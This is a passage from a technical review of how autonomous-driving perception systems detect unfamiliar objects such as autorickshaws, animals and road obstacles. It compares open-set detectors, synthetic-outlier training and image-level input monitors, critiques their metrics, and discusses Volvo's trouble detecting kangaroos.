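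The change of country harms UNO's recognition of familiar categories much less. Its mIoU on the 19 known categories is 73.7 after training in India and 68.1 after training on Cityscapes. This loss of about six points is far smaller than the 36 points Varma and colleagues measured in 2018, so networks with large pretrained components can evidently segment Indian roads quite well without Indian training images. Part of the improvement may come from Laskar and colleagues' labelling rules, which count drivable ground beside the road as road. EAM loses seven points, but RbA, which uses a smaller pretrained network, loses 15.

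Restricting the test to the road surface changes the ranking. PixOOD then has an AP of 92.3 after training on Cityscapes, almost the same as the 93.1 after training on Indian data, and its FPR95 is only 5.1%. UNO's AP falls from 94.0 to 66.3. Laskar and colleagues attribute the shift's smaller effect on this test to road surfaces being similar across countries. A good result for obstacles on the road therefore doesn't imply a good result in a crowded scene, where PixOOD flags many ordinary pixels as anomalies.

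An object's size also affects how well some methods detect it. PixOOD's F1 score over the whole scene is 51.2 for large unknown objects but 20.3 for very large ones, while RbA scores about 70 on both. A pixel in the middle of a large object contains little evidence of the object's outline, so methods that judge single pixels would probably have trouble with a nearby autorickshaw too.

ISSU can't confirm this, because Laskar and colleagues considered autorickshaws too common on Indian roads to count as anomalies and labelled them void, so the evaluation ignores them. That makes sense for a system trained in India, but a network trained only on Cityscapes still has no label for them. Someone could use IDD's original pixel labels to repeat the 2019 comparison of cars and autorickshaws with the newer methods.

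## Detectors trained to report unknown road users

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so every pixel of an autorickshaw gets an OOD score, but a detector outputs only a short list of boxes. If no box covers the autorickshaw, there is nothing to score. Several research groups have therefore trained detectors to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects and label them "unknown".

### Ignored objects and mislabelled objects

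A detector can either ignore an unknown object or draw a box around it and give it a known label, such as "car" for an autorickshaw. Both are errors.

Detectors often ignore unknown objects because ordinary training treats anything unlabelled as background. In *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*, Bunel, Guériau and colleagues (2024) point out that Faster R-CNN therefore filters out unknown objects twice, first when it proposes candidate boxes and again when it classifies them.

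In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) consider ignoring an object worse than mislabelling it, since a car can still react to a mislabelled object. This argument is strongest when the object is similar in size and speed to what the label describes.

### Unknown recall, open-set error and wilderness impact

**Unknown recall** is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels as unknown.

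**Absolute open-set error** (A-OSE) is the number of boxes that a detector places on unknown objects but labels as a known class. It grows with the number of unknown objects in the test, so *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) divides it by that number to get a normalised error.

**Wilderness impact** (WI) measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of the known labels:

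WI = (precision on known objects alone) / (precision with unknown objects added) − 1

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on a test without unknown objects, and 80 are correct, so its precision is 0.80. Adding 100 unknown objects to the test produces 10 more boxes with known labels, all wrong, and precision falls to 80 / 110, or 0.73. WI is then 0.10, and A-OSE is 10. If the detector also labels 20 of the unknown objects "unknown", its unknown recall is 20%, and it misses the remaining 70.

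A detector that ignored all 100 by treating them as background would have a perfect A-OSE and a perfect WI. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) makes this point about the usual form of WI. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) notes that neither metric penalizes labelling a known object "unknown".

This weakness affects a comparison by Bunel and colleagues, who tested a method called ORE on CODA, a set of real road images with unusual objects. ORE had an A-OSE of 431, compared with 2,663 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. But it reported only 3% of the unknown objects and found 26% of the known ones, compared with 44% for Faster R-CNN. Its A-OSE was probably low in large part because it drew fewer boxes.

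### ORDER: labels withheld within one country

The main experiment on Indian roads also builds on ORE. In *ORDER* (2021), Singh, Rai and colleagues adapted ORE to road scenes and tested the adapted version on IDD and BDD100K separately. They published the method again in *New Objects on the Road?* (2022), with the same main results.

They divided each dataset's categories at random into three groups and taught the detector one group at a time.

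| Stage | IDD | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person, bicycle, train, truck, traffic sign | Pedestrian, motorcycle, traffic sign, bus |
| 2 | Traffic light, bus, car, rider, trailer | Bicycle, train, traffic light |
| 3 | Motorcycle, caravan, animal, autorickshaw, vehicle fallback | Car, rider, truck |

After stage 1, all categories from the later stages count as unknown. On IDD, these include cars. The detector then receives the stage 2 labels, leaving only the stage 3 categories unknown. After stage 3, all the categories are known.

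*New Objects on the Road?* opens with the example of a car that has learned to drive on German streets and encounters an autorickshaw in India. The experiment, however, uses training and test images from the same dataset. This makes it a cleaner test of semantic shift, since the light, dust and cameras stay much the same. But the withheld objects can appear unlabelled in the training images, whereas a detector trained in Germany would never have seen an autorickshaw.

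#### How the detector learns "unknown"

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) introduced ORE, a detector that learns from unlabelled objects. When a candidate box looks like an object but overlaps no label, ORE treats it as an example of "unknown". During training, it groups the features of each category together and pushes different categories apart.

ORE then separates known from unknown objects by their energy, which in its simplest form is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_k) over the raw scores z_k. Unlike the softmax, energy depends on the absolute size of the scores. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4. Lowering every score by ten leaves the softmax output unchanged but raises the energy to 7.6, which suggests an object that resembles none of the known categories.

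Singh and colleagues add a step called Feature-Mix. Faster R-CNN summarises each candidate box as a list of numbers, its feature vector f. Feature-Mix combines the vector of a known object with that of an unknown one:

f_mix = λ f_known + (1 − λ) f_unknown

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. An additional classifier learns to recognise the unknown object in the mixture. If a car had the features (4, 0) and an autorickshaw (4, 2), an equal mixture would be (4, 1), and only the second number would distinguish it from a car. Training on such mixtures should therefore make the network rely on features that known objects lack. The training target is unclear, because the papers call it the true label but give a formula in which it is the classifier's own best guess.

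Feature-Mix needs examples of unknown objects, which Singh and colleagues take from a small validation set that also contains known objects. ORE uses such a set too. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that without training on this set, ORE's mAP on known categories fell from 58.5 to 54.0, and it labelled many known objects as unknown. Neither method therefore shows how well a detector can report unknown objects when no labelled examples of them are available.

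#### Small objects

Many boxes in road images are small, and the same category can appear at very different sizes. Singh and colleagues address this partly by training on large objects first, then adding medium-sized and finally small ones. They also replace the usual penalty for badly fitting boxes with a "focal regression loss":

loss = (1 − IoU)^γ* × (1 − IoU)², where γ* = γ + log log (image area / box area)

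They write that the higher exponent for small boxes increases the penalty on those boxes. In the formula in both papers, however, a higher exponent lowers the penalty, because 1 − IoU is at most 1 and raising such a number to a higher power makes it smaller. With their IDD setting of γ = 0.4, natural logarithms and an IoU of 0.5, the loss is 0.07 for a box covering 1% of the image and 0.15 for one covering 25%. The new loss still raised mAP on IDD's first stage from 35.0 to 36.6, so either the code differs from the formula or something other than a larger penalty on small boxes caused the improvement.

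#### Results against ORE

The table compares ORDER with ORE and with a Faster R-CNN that continues training on each new group. The "per 100" column shows A-OSE divided by the number of unknown objects in the test images. This figure is approximate because a detector can predict several boxes for one object.

| Dataset and stage | Method | A-OSE | Per 100 | WI | mAP on known categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
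| IDD, stage 1 | Faster R-CNN | 21,539 | 22 | 0.096 | 35.8 |
| | ORE | 13,149 | 14 | 0.107 | 35.0 |
| | ORDER | 10,353 | 11 | 0.100 | 35.2 |
| IDD, stage 2 | Faster R-CNN | 21,134 | 52 | 0.063 | 24.5 |
| | ORE | 13,507 | 33 | 0.060 | 22.3 |
| | ORDER | 10,879 | 27 | 0.065 | 25.0 |
| BDD100K, stage 1 | Faster R-CNN | 12,628 | 9 | 0.046 | 46.0 |
| | ORE | 6,186 | 5 | 0.032 | 44.4 |
| | ORDER | 2,859 | 2 | 0.030 | 46.5 |
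| BDD100K, stage 2 | Faster R-CNN | 14,738 | 14 | 0.024 | 32.3 |
| | ORE | 5,028 | 5 | 0.018 | 29.4 |
| | ORDER | 3,353 | 3 | 0.010 | 33.9 |

ORDER makes fewer labelling errors on unknown objects than ORE in every case, without losing accuracy on known categories. WI also improves on BDD100K. On IDD, ORDER's WI in stage 1 is better than ORE's but worse than the plain Faster R-CNN's, and in stage 2 it is the worst of the three. Singh and colleagues nevertheless write that ORDER beats ORE in every column.

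On IDD, the raw A-OSE hardly changes between the stages, although the number of unknown objects falls from 96,035 to 40,831. ORDER's error rate therefore rises from about 11 to 27 per 100 unknown objects, probably because the detector has now learned cars, buses and riders, so it has more plausible wrong labels for autorickshaws and motorcycles. Motorcycles make up about 63% of the boxes in IDD's third group and autorickshaws about 20%, so the stage 2 result is mostly about motorcycles. The papers give no separate figures for either.

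They don't report unknown recall either, so readers can't tell whether ORDER labelled the other objects "unknown" or drew no box around them. In the test of individual components, adding Feature-Mix lowered A-OSE from 13,084 to 10,563, but it also lowered mAP on known categories from 36.6 to 33.9, as one would expect if the detector had become more reluctant to assign known labels in general. Starting training with large objects recovered about half of the lost mAP.

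Learning the categories in stages also lowers accuracy. After stage 3, ORDER has an mAP of 24.9 on all 15 IDD categories, slightly above ORE's 24.5. In the comparison described earlier, a Faster R-CNN trained on all 15 at once reached 42.2. On BDD100K, ORDER's advantage over ORE is larger (37.6 against 31.7), but training on all categories at once gave 54.3.

### UNCOVER: everyday objects as examples of "unknown"

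Schmarje and colleagues used a different source of training examples for their detector, UNCOVER. It is based on YOLOX, a fast detector that predicts boxes directly from the image. UNCOVER learns eight kinds of road user from Cityscapes or BDD100K and has one extra category for OOD objects.

The examples for the "OOD" category come from COCO and LVIS, a much more detailed labelling of COCO's photographs. Objects that match one of the eight road-user categories keep that label, and all others become "OOD". UNCOVER builds each training image as a collage of four pictures, two of them from COCO or LVIS, then blends it with another street image to make the difference between everyday photographs and road scenes less obvious.

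The detector also predicts an **occupancy score**, the share of a predicted box that labelled objects cover. Suppose two cars, each 100 pixels wide, stand side by side, and a predicted box of the same size covers half of each. Its IoU with either car is only 0.33, but its occupancy is 1. Occupancy measures whether a region contains objects, even if the box fits none of them well. When occupancy is high enough, UNCOVER keeps some boxes that its normal confidence threshold would reject, and labels them OOD.

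Removing the occupancy prediction lowered recall on Cityscapes' unknown objects from 15.7% to 8.4%, while removing the OOD category lowered it to 13.6%. Neither addition had much effect on mAP for known categories, which was 35.9 with both and 36.0 for the original YOLOX.

#### The depth filter

An optional last step removes false alarms caused by shadows and road markings. It uses a depth map, typically from a stereo camera, which gives the distance to each point in the image. In a box around a patch of flat road, distance increases steadily from bottom to top, whereas the front of an upright object is at nearly the same distance throughout. The filter keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show little change in depth. Distant boxes nearly always pass because the depth map is too coarse to show changes there.

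For UNCOVER trained on Cityscapes, the filter lowered the false positive rate on the road surface from 6.0 to 4.6 per thousand and left recall unchanged. Schmarje and colleagues also claim an average gain in recall of 4.1% across methods and datasets. More than half of that comes from one row, in which the recall of UNCOVER trained on BDD100K rises from 13.9% to 17.9% on Cityscapes. Two other tables in the paper give 17.9% for the same detector without the filter, so the gain is probably a mistake. Without that gain, the average would be about 2%.

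#### Results on unknown objects

The next table shows unknown recall in percent. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO are open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for the objects named in a text prompt. Schmarje and colleagues prompted them with a list of possible obstacles, partly written by ChatGPT.

| Detector | Images per second | Cityscapes: caravans, trailers, "dynamic" | BDD100K: traffic signs and lights | Fishyscapes: lost cargo | SegmentMeIfYouCan: obstacles |
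|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCOVER, trained on Cityscapes | 26 | 15.7 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 77.8 |
| UNCOVER, trained on BDD100K | 26 | 17.9 | 84.4 | 55.8 | 88.9 |
| YOLO-World | 31 | 12.2 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 62.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 6 | 30.5 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 93.3 |

UNCOVER finds more unknown objects than YOLO-World at a similar speed. Grounding DINO finds even more on most of the sets, but it processes only six images per second.

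Each detector could use its 100 best guesses, so recall is a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise at a practical threshold. Some of the sets are also small. On a further set of varied anomalies, every published recall is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests that the set has only 16 objects. UNCOVER's scores of 93.8% and 100% there would then differ by a single object.

The BDD100K column includes a change of country, but not a change to unstructured roads. UNCOVER finds 84% of American signs and lights after training on American images but 39% after training on Cityscapes. Its mAP on known categories in BDD100K also drops, from 30.3 to 14.1. Schmarje and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to Cityscapes being the smaller dataset. Traffic signs and lights are an odd choice of unknown object, because COCO labels traffic lights, so UNCOVER can learn them as examples of its OOD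 category.

### Are caravans and trailers really unknown?

Cityscapes' unknown objects at first seem more convincing than IDD's, because the training categories include neither caravans nor trailers and the doubts about IDD's caravan labels don't apply. Cityscapes doesn't separate individual objects under its "dynamic" label, so Schmarje and colleagues drew a box around each connected patch of pixels.

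But unknown objects from the same dataset may also appear in the training images. Cityscapes' own evaluation excludes caravans and trailers, but Schmarje and colleagues don't say whether they masked these objects when training UNCOVER or left them in the images without labels.

If caravans were masked during training, the loss skipped those regions, and the detector was trained neither to detect caravans nor to ignore them. It could still have processed images containing caravans, so they would be unlabelled rather than wholly new. If the caravans were left unmasked, the detector learned to treat them as background, which would make them harder to detect than an object it had never encountered.

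In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) measured this second effect with artificial objects. When they removed the labels from 2,741 unusual objects but left the objects in the training images, AP on a set of real anomalies fell from 26.0 to 20.0 for one detector and from 29.3 to 20.1 for another. Unlabelled caravans could therefore have lowered UNCOVER's recall in the same way.

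Training on Cityscapes images is unlikely to be the main reason for the low recall on the group of objects that includes caravans, trailers, bins and bags. The version of UNCOVER trained on BDD100K never used Cityscapes images, and it still finds only 17.9% of these objects. Schmarje and colleagues attribute the low recall to the objects' small size and poor visibility. Because the paper reports a single figure for the whole group, the recall for caravans alone could be much higher or lower.

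### Why an autorickshaw may be found but mislabelled

Montoya and colleagues tested how an unknown object's resemblance to known ones affects each kind of error. They trained detectors on Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday categories, and sorted photographs of unknown objects into "near" and "far" by resemblance to those categories. Foxes and zebras are near because Pascal VOC includes dogs and horses. They used a third group, "farther", for detectors trained on BDD100K, because everyday photographs have little in common with the road users in that dataset.

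The detectors found near objects more often than farther ones, but they also labeled near objects as known classes more often. On average, they correctly reported about 14% of near objects as unknown. For farther objects, the figure was about 3% with scores based on the detector's output, such as maximum softmax, and about 9% with scores based on its internal features. In every group, the detectors produced no usable detection for most unknown objects.

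AUROC and FPR95 did not show this difference. Both are calculated only from the boxes a detector draws, so an object it misses doesn't worsen either score. On an older benchmark, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box above its confidence threshold in 59% of the images in one test set, so the published AUROC for such a test covers only the remaining 41%.

An autorickshaw has wheels, headlights and a windscreen, and it drives in traffic. A detector trained on Western roads is therefore likely to propose a box around it, and the classifier is then likely to label it "car" or another vehicle. A handcart piled high with furniture has fewer of these features, so the detector may never propose a box. The higher error rate on IDD after ORDER had learned cars and buses is consistent with this explanation.

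This remains an inference, because Montoya and colleagues tested no autorickshaws. Their comparison between near and farther objects also changes the training data, and the farther photographs differ from BDD100K in scenery and camera as well as in content. The detectors may have missed some objects for those reasons.

### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

If detectors ignore strange objects because training treats them as background, labelled examples in realistic positions should help. To create such examples, Ilyas and colleagues used ChatGPT to list 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, including penguins, sofas and tyres. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to add these objects to real street images, either on empty road or in place of an existing road user.

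The researchers used Grounding DINO to check each result and draw a tight box around the new object. They then trained ordinary detectors on the altered images, with one extra category for all unusual objects. The main training set has 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial objects.

AP on a set of road obstacles rose from 1.3 with the rough boxes that had guided the image generator to 46.9 with Grounding DINO's corrected boxes.

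On OoDIS, a benchmark that scores each unusual object separately, the best versions have an AP of 57.6 on road obstacles, 29.4 on varied anomalies and 39.2 on Fishyscapes. The best earlier method, which relies on text prompts, scores 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 respectively. All scores are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

A comparison with VOS shows why detectors need training to propose boxes for objects they would otherwise ignore. VOS also creates artificial outliers, but only as feature vectors, which teach the detector to classify boxes it has already proposed. It found 2.9% of the road obstacles, while a detector trained on the painted images found 85.2%. On the varied anomalies, a detector without outlier training found slightly more objects than the new method (60.9% against 57.3%), but it produced 6,772 false boxes, compared with 1,222 for the new method.

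The benefit extends to objects outside the list of 90. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 kinds of object that also occur in the test sets and retrained, one detector lost at most 1.5 points of AP and another lost up to 3.6. The second detector lost slightly more when they removed 20 unrelated kinds instead, so the variety of examples seems to matter more than an exact match with the test objects.

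This training slightly reduces accuracy on known categories. One detector's mAP fell from 40.8 to 38.8, with bicycles and trailers losing more than three points each. Trailers are a known category here, unlike in UNCOVER. Using a quarter of the artificial objects gave most of the benefit with almost no loss on known categories.

None of the test sets comes from Indian roads, and the list of 90 objects has no autorickshaw or handcart. Most of the objects look nothing like a vehicle, so they teach the detector to notice strange things on the road, not to tell an unfamiliar vehicle from a car. Teaching it to make that distinction may be harder to do without worsening detection of the known categories. In 1,307 cases, Stable Diffusion replaced a car with another car instead of the requested object. When these cars kept the "unusual" label, AP for ordinary cars was 51.0, compared with 54.7 after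 the researchers corrected the labels. An autorickshaw differs from a car much more than those repainted cars did, but no experiment has measured whether training a detector to report autorickshaws as unknown would lower AP for cars by a similar amount.

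## Animals absent from the training data

Animals appear on roads, unlike most of the artificial objects in these experiments. Volvo found that a system developed around one country's animals can fail on another's.

### Volvo's animal detection in Australia

Drivers in Sweden often collide with moose, so Volvo built large-animal detection into its cars. In 2015 the company sent a team to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos at the roadside. Volvo said in a press release that it had previously studied moose, reindeer and cows, and that kangaroos are smaller and move more erratically. It planned a system that would detect kangaroos with radar and a camera and brake automatically.

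Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos after 18 months, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo seems further away while it is in the air and closer again when it lands.

Just Auto says the problem arose because the software used the road surface as a reference point. The Drive adds that the system estimated how far away an animal was by looking at where it appeared to be standing. The weakness had not shown up with moose because they stay fairly level with the ground as they move.

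The usual geometry for a single camera shows how hopping could cause such an error. Suppose a camera at height h looks horizontally along a flat road. A point on the road at distance d appears y pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels:

y = f h / d, and so d = f h / y

The program finds the animal's feet in the image, measures y and calculates d. If the feet are actually at height a above the road, they appear closer to the horizon, and the calculated distance is too large:

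calculated distance = d × h / (h − a)

With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, a kangaroo 30 metres away seems to be 40 metres away when its feet are 35 centimetres off the ground, and 60 metres away when they are 70 centimetres off the ground. When it lands, the estimate drops back to 30 metres. A car at 100 km/h takes about 0.36 seconds to cover 10 metres, the smaller of the two errors, while Volvo gives its system's reaction time as 0.05 seconds. Speeds calculated from these distances would also wrongly show the animal rushing away from the car and then towards it.

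The error in estimating distance would remain even if the camera recognised every kangaroo. More images labelled "kangaroo" wouldn't correct it, which may be one reason why 18 months of research didn't solve the problem. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score for unfamiliar categories wouldn't necessarily catch it either.

Pickett's explanation is incomplete because Volvo's system also has a radar, which measures distance directly, and it is unclear why the radar didn't correct the camera's estimate. The news reports are based on the same ABC interview. Pickett's quoted remarks are good evidence that Volvo had a problem, but they include no detection rates or distance errors to show how large it was.

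Kangaroos account for 80% of collisions with animals in Australia, according to motoring association figures cited by ITS International. FutureFive Australia reported that Volvo promised the problem of detecting kangaroos would not affect the introduction of driverless cars there, but called it critical to solve beforehand.

According to an undated Volvo Cars manual page, the company's City Safety system can detect large animals such as elk and horses, but not every large animal. It performs well only when the camera has a clear side view of the body's outline and the animal moves in a way that is normal for it.

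### Removing animals from the training images

A controlled test of unfamiliar animals requires training images that don't contain them. In *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) removed every image with a "ground animal" label from the Mapillary Vistas training set, however small the animal was.

Bevandić and colleagues trained another network on data that included images from WildDash, a collection of difficult road scenes, some of which show animals on the road. The network then treated animals in other WildDash images as familiar, although it had no animal category. They think the animals in the training images are the likely cause.

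Their method uses a separate network only to decide whether each pixel belongs to a familiar road scene. Its familiar examples come from Vistas and its unfamiliar ones from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers used 544,546 ImageNet photographs with a box around the main object. They used some of these photographs on their own and pasted the boxed part of others into street images, where it covered 5% of the pixels.

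ImageNet contains many photographs of animals, so the network had already trained on images of the animals treated as unfamiliar. They were absent only from the road scenes in its training data. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can transfer its knowledge of animals from everyday photographs to streets, which is easier than recognising something it has never encountered.

Only eight Vistas images had animals that covered at least 0.7% of the image, the minimum for the test. Bevandić and colleagues therefore created larger test sets by pasting in animals from Pascal VOC. They also made three control sets by pasting objects from driving images elsewhere in the same image or into other driving images. The table shows AP for detecting unfamiliar pixels, with maximum softmax from a Cityscapes-trained network for comparison.

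| Test set | Images | Smallest share of image | Maximum softmax | Separate OOD network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real animals in Vistas | 8 | 0.7% | 6.1 | 25.6 |
| Pasted animals, enlarged where necessary | 369 | 10% | 28.8 | 87.9 |
| Pasted animals, original size | 31 | 1% | 9.9 | 78.6 |
| Control: Cityscapes objects in other Cityscapes images | 288 | 0.5% | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Control: Vistas objects in Cityscapes images | 1,543 | 0.5% | 7.4 | 34.1 |
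| Control: objects moved within one Vistas image | 1,873 | 0.5% | 5.7 | 19.7 |

The OOD network does much better than maximum softmax on real animals, but it scores less than a third as high on them as on the enlarged pasted ones. Part of this difference comes from the metric, because random scoring gives an AP roughly equal to the share of unfamiliar pixels. Chance is therefore at least 10 on the enlarged animals and may be only about 1 on the real ones. But the network still scores 78.6 on pasted animals at their original size, which can be almost as small as the real ones.

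### Why pasted objects are a flawed test

A cow pasted into a road scene has a sharp outline, the light and grain of another photograph, and often an impossible position, such as halfway up a building. A network can mark its pixels as unfamiliar for any of these reasons, not only because cows were absent from its training data.

The control sets test whether the network responds to signs of pasting. They contain objects from ordinary driving images, so a network that responded only to unfamiliar categories should score close to chance on them. The OOD network scores 19.7 on objects moved within the same image. The camera and light are identical there, so the likely clues are the outline and the unusual position. It scores 34.1 on Vistas objects in Cityscapes images, where the camera differs too. Bevandić and colleagues conclude that part of the network's success on pasted animals comes from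 recognising that they were pasted.

The controls don't show exactly how much of the success this explains. A cow from Pascal VOC may also be easier to spot than a car from Vistas because the cow is unfamiliar. The network had an unusual advantage with pasted objects because its training images contained hundreds of thousands of them.

Real animals are a fairer test, but the result is imprecise because a single image could considerably change an average over only eight. In the paper's three examples, the network outlines one animal accurately and responds to the animals in the other two.

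Pasting objects into images is less of a problem in training than in testing. If a network trained on pasted objects then finds real ones, it can't have detected them by the edges that pasting leaves. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, trained with synthetic penguins and sofas but used real anomalies as well as Fishyscapes in their final tests. A benchmark that pastes animals into its test images should at least include pasted cars as a control.

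### A deer labelled as a pedestrian

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) open *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* with a photograph in which a detector labels a deer as a pedestrian with high confidence. They trained detectors on BDD100K videos with eight categories of road user, none of them an animal. A car that mistakes a deer for a pedestrian might still brake, but it could wrongly predict how the deer will move.

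To make such labels less confident, Du and colleagues train the detector on artificial unknown objects built from its own videos, a method they call STUD. For each labelled object, such as a car, STUD examines candidate boxes in three nearby frames. It ranks the boxes by energy, a score that is high when an object resembles none of the known categories. It then keeps the middle fifth, leaving out boxes that probably show known objects or are obviously background.

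It then compares the features of each remaining box j with those of the labelled object i. The squared distance between them is s_ij, and each box receives a weight:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_ik) over all remaining boxes k)

The artificial unknown object is the average of the boxes' features, using these weights. If two boxes have squared distances of 1 and 3 from the car, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the result mostly resembles the box that is less like a car. Training then lowers the energy of known objects and raises the energy of the artificial unknowns.

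Du and colleagues tested the detectors on COCO photographs and nuImages road images that contained no objects from the BDD100K categories. The table gives FPR95 with known objects as the positive class, so it is the percentage of unknown objects that are classified as known. ResNet-50 and RegNetX are alternative networks for extracting image features.

| Method | COCO, ResNet-50 | nuImages, ResNet-50 | COCO, RegNetX | nuImages, RegNetX |
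|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.1 | 94.0 | 80.1 | 93.1 |
| Best competing method | 63.1 | 79.0 | 53.0 | 63.6 |
| STUD | 52.2 | 77.6 | 52.5 | 79.8 |

With ResNet-50, STUD mistakes 52% of COCO's unknown objects for known ones, compared with 90% for maximum softmax. Its mAP on known categories falls only slightly, from 31.0 to 30.5. Its 11-point lead over the best competitor shrinks to half a point with RegNetX.

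On nuImages, the set closer to actual driving, STUD has almost no advantage. Its 1.5-point lead with ResNet-50 is smaller than the 3.0-point standard deviation across training runs. With RegNetX, a method that looks for unusual correlations among features has a much lower FPR95, although STUD has the higher AUROC (76.6 against 67.5).

These figures average over the many kinds of unknown object in COCO and nuImages, not just animals. The deer is a single example, and the averages don't show how often STUD would correct that mistake. The unknown objects that Du and colleagues point out in BDD100K are billboards, traffic cones, bridges and street lights. Training on these might do little to help a detector with a deer, which has legs and a head and so resembles a pedestrian more than a billboard does. The deer would be an example of the "near" unknown objects discussed earlier, which detectors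 tend to find but mislabel.

### Animals inserted into lidar scans

Pasting objects into a lidar scan raises the same problem, even though the scan has no colour or texture. In *UOD*, Choi, Um and Jeong (2024) trained lidar detectors on cars, pedestrians and cyclists from the German KITTI dataset. They deleted the points of trucks, vans and other categories from the training scans so that the detectors wouldn't learn to treat these objects as background. For one test, they copied the points of animals recorded in nuScenes into KITTI scenes.

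The standard SECOND detector almost never drew a well-fitting box around an animal. Even with up to 500 boxes per scene, it found 16.8% of the animals at an IoU threshold of 0.10, 2.1% at 0.25 and none at 0.40.

Choi and colleagues then added an "anomaly" category, whose training examples were chairs, desks, tables, bookshelves and beds taken from indoor scans and pasted into the street scenes at various sizes. They also gave the detector a separate output for whether a box contains any object, so that it could keep a box without assigning it a known category. Recall for animals rose to 38.0% at a threshold of 0.10, 17.1% at 0.25 and 4.0% at 0.40.

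Results for real unknown objects and pasted furniture help interpret this improvement. The real objects are those labelled "Misc" in KITTI. The furniture belongs to types not used in training, such as sofas and bathtubs, but comes from the same indoor collection.

| Unknown objects | Recall at IoU 0.25, before | After | FPR95, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real "Misc" objects in KITTI | 35.7 | 48.9 | 78.1 | 55.1 |
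| Pasted nuScenes animals | 2.1 | 17.1 | 61.4 | 26.3 |
| Pasted indoor furniture | 25.3 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 9.4 |

Both measures improve most on furniture, which most resembles the training examples, and least on real objects. This suggests that the detector partly learned what pasted indoor scans look like. Even the improvement on real objects may be overstated, because Choi and colleagues took the sizes of the resized furniture from KITTI's "Misc" objects.

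The animals also come from a scanner with half as many beams as KITTI's, so their points form a different pattern from the rest of the scene. Pasting nuScenes cars into KITTI in the same way would show how much this pattern helps the detector label an object as unfamiliar.

The AUROC for animals is 95.9 after the new training, but a detector can score well on an animal it hasn't located. When no box overlaps an animal, the evaluation uses the score of the nearest unmatched box instead. The detector still misses 62% of animals at the lowest IoU threshold, so recall is more informative for a car that has to stop for them.

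### Why "animal" is a hard category

Objects labelled "car" have similar shapes and move in similar ways, but the label "animal" covers dogs, cows, deer and kangaroos, which differ in size, outline and gait. A kangaroo's outline also changes as it sits, stands and hops. A detector trained on cows may therefore have learned little that helps it detect kangaroos, even if the dataset labels both as "animal".

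Examples are also scarce. Vistas has 20,000 training and validation images, but only eight contained animals large enough for Bevandić and colleagues' test. Still, the category can be learned, since average precision for animals is 26 on IDD but 77 on DriveIndia.

A test that withholds the label is harder to interpret than a supervised one, because its result depends on which animals it contains. Laskar and colleagues' 2025 benchmark for Indian roads includes real animals among its unknown objects, which avoids the problem of pasting animals into images. But its scores combine animals with other kinds of object, so a method could score well overall and still miss most cattle.

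Detecting a herd on the road is a different task from detecting a single animal at the verge. The animals in a herd hide parts of one another, which is a problem for any system that relies on a complete outline, as Volvo's does. But a car can stop for a herd after detecting only one animal, or after recognising that something is blocking the road, so low recall for individual animals may matter little.

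A single deer at the verge is usually easier to outline than a herd, but the car has only one chance to detect it. The road is clear, so a check for obstacles on the driving surface finds nothing. The car also has to predict whether the animal is about to cross, which depends on how that kind of animal moves. Pixel scores obscure the difference between the two cases because a nearby herd covers far more pixels than a distant deer and so counts far more.

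## Monitors that judge the whole camera image

A driving system can also use input monitoring, which checks each camera frame as a whole before the system relies on the objects found in it. If the frame looks unlike the training images, the car can slow down or hand over control. Input monitoring gives one score per frame, whereas the pixel-level scores discussed earlier also show where in the image the problem is.

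Keser, Orhan and colleagues tested such monitors on images of Indian roads in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They treated Cityscapes validation images as in-distribution and all IDD images as out-of-distribution, regardless of the objects in them.

### Turning a frame into a familiarity score

The monitor passes the frame through an image encoder, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. One of the encoders, CLIP, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The encoder turns the frame into a feature vector f, a list of at least several hundred numbers. Keser and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and fit a second, much simpler model to the vectors of the Cityscapes training images. The monitor treats a new frame as unfamiliar if its vector lies where there are few or no training vectors.

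The simplest such model is the average training vector, f̄. The score is the cosine of the angle between this average and the new vector:

score = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Suppose the encoder produces only two features, and two training images have the vectors (4, 1) and (2, 1). Their average is (3, 1). A new frame at (6, 2) points in the same direction as the average, so it scores 1. A frame at (1, 3) scores (3 + 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6, so it is less familiar.

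A single average works badly if the training images form separate groups. If half of them lie near (4, 0) and half near (0, 4), the average is (2, 2). A frame at (3, 3) belongs to neither group but gets a perfect score of 1, while the training images score only 0.71.

A **Gaussian mixture** avoids this by fitting several bell-shaped clouds to the training vectors:

p(f) = sum of π_k N(f | μ_k, Σ_k) over all clouds k

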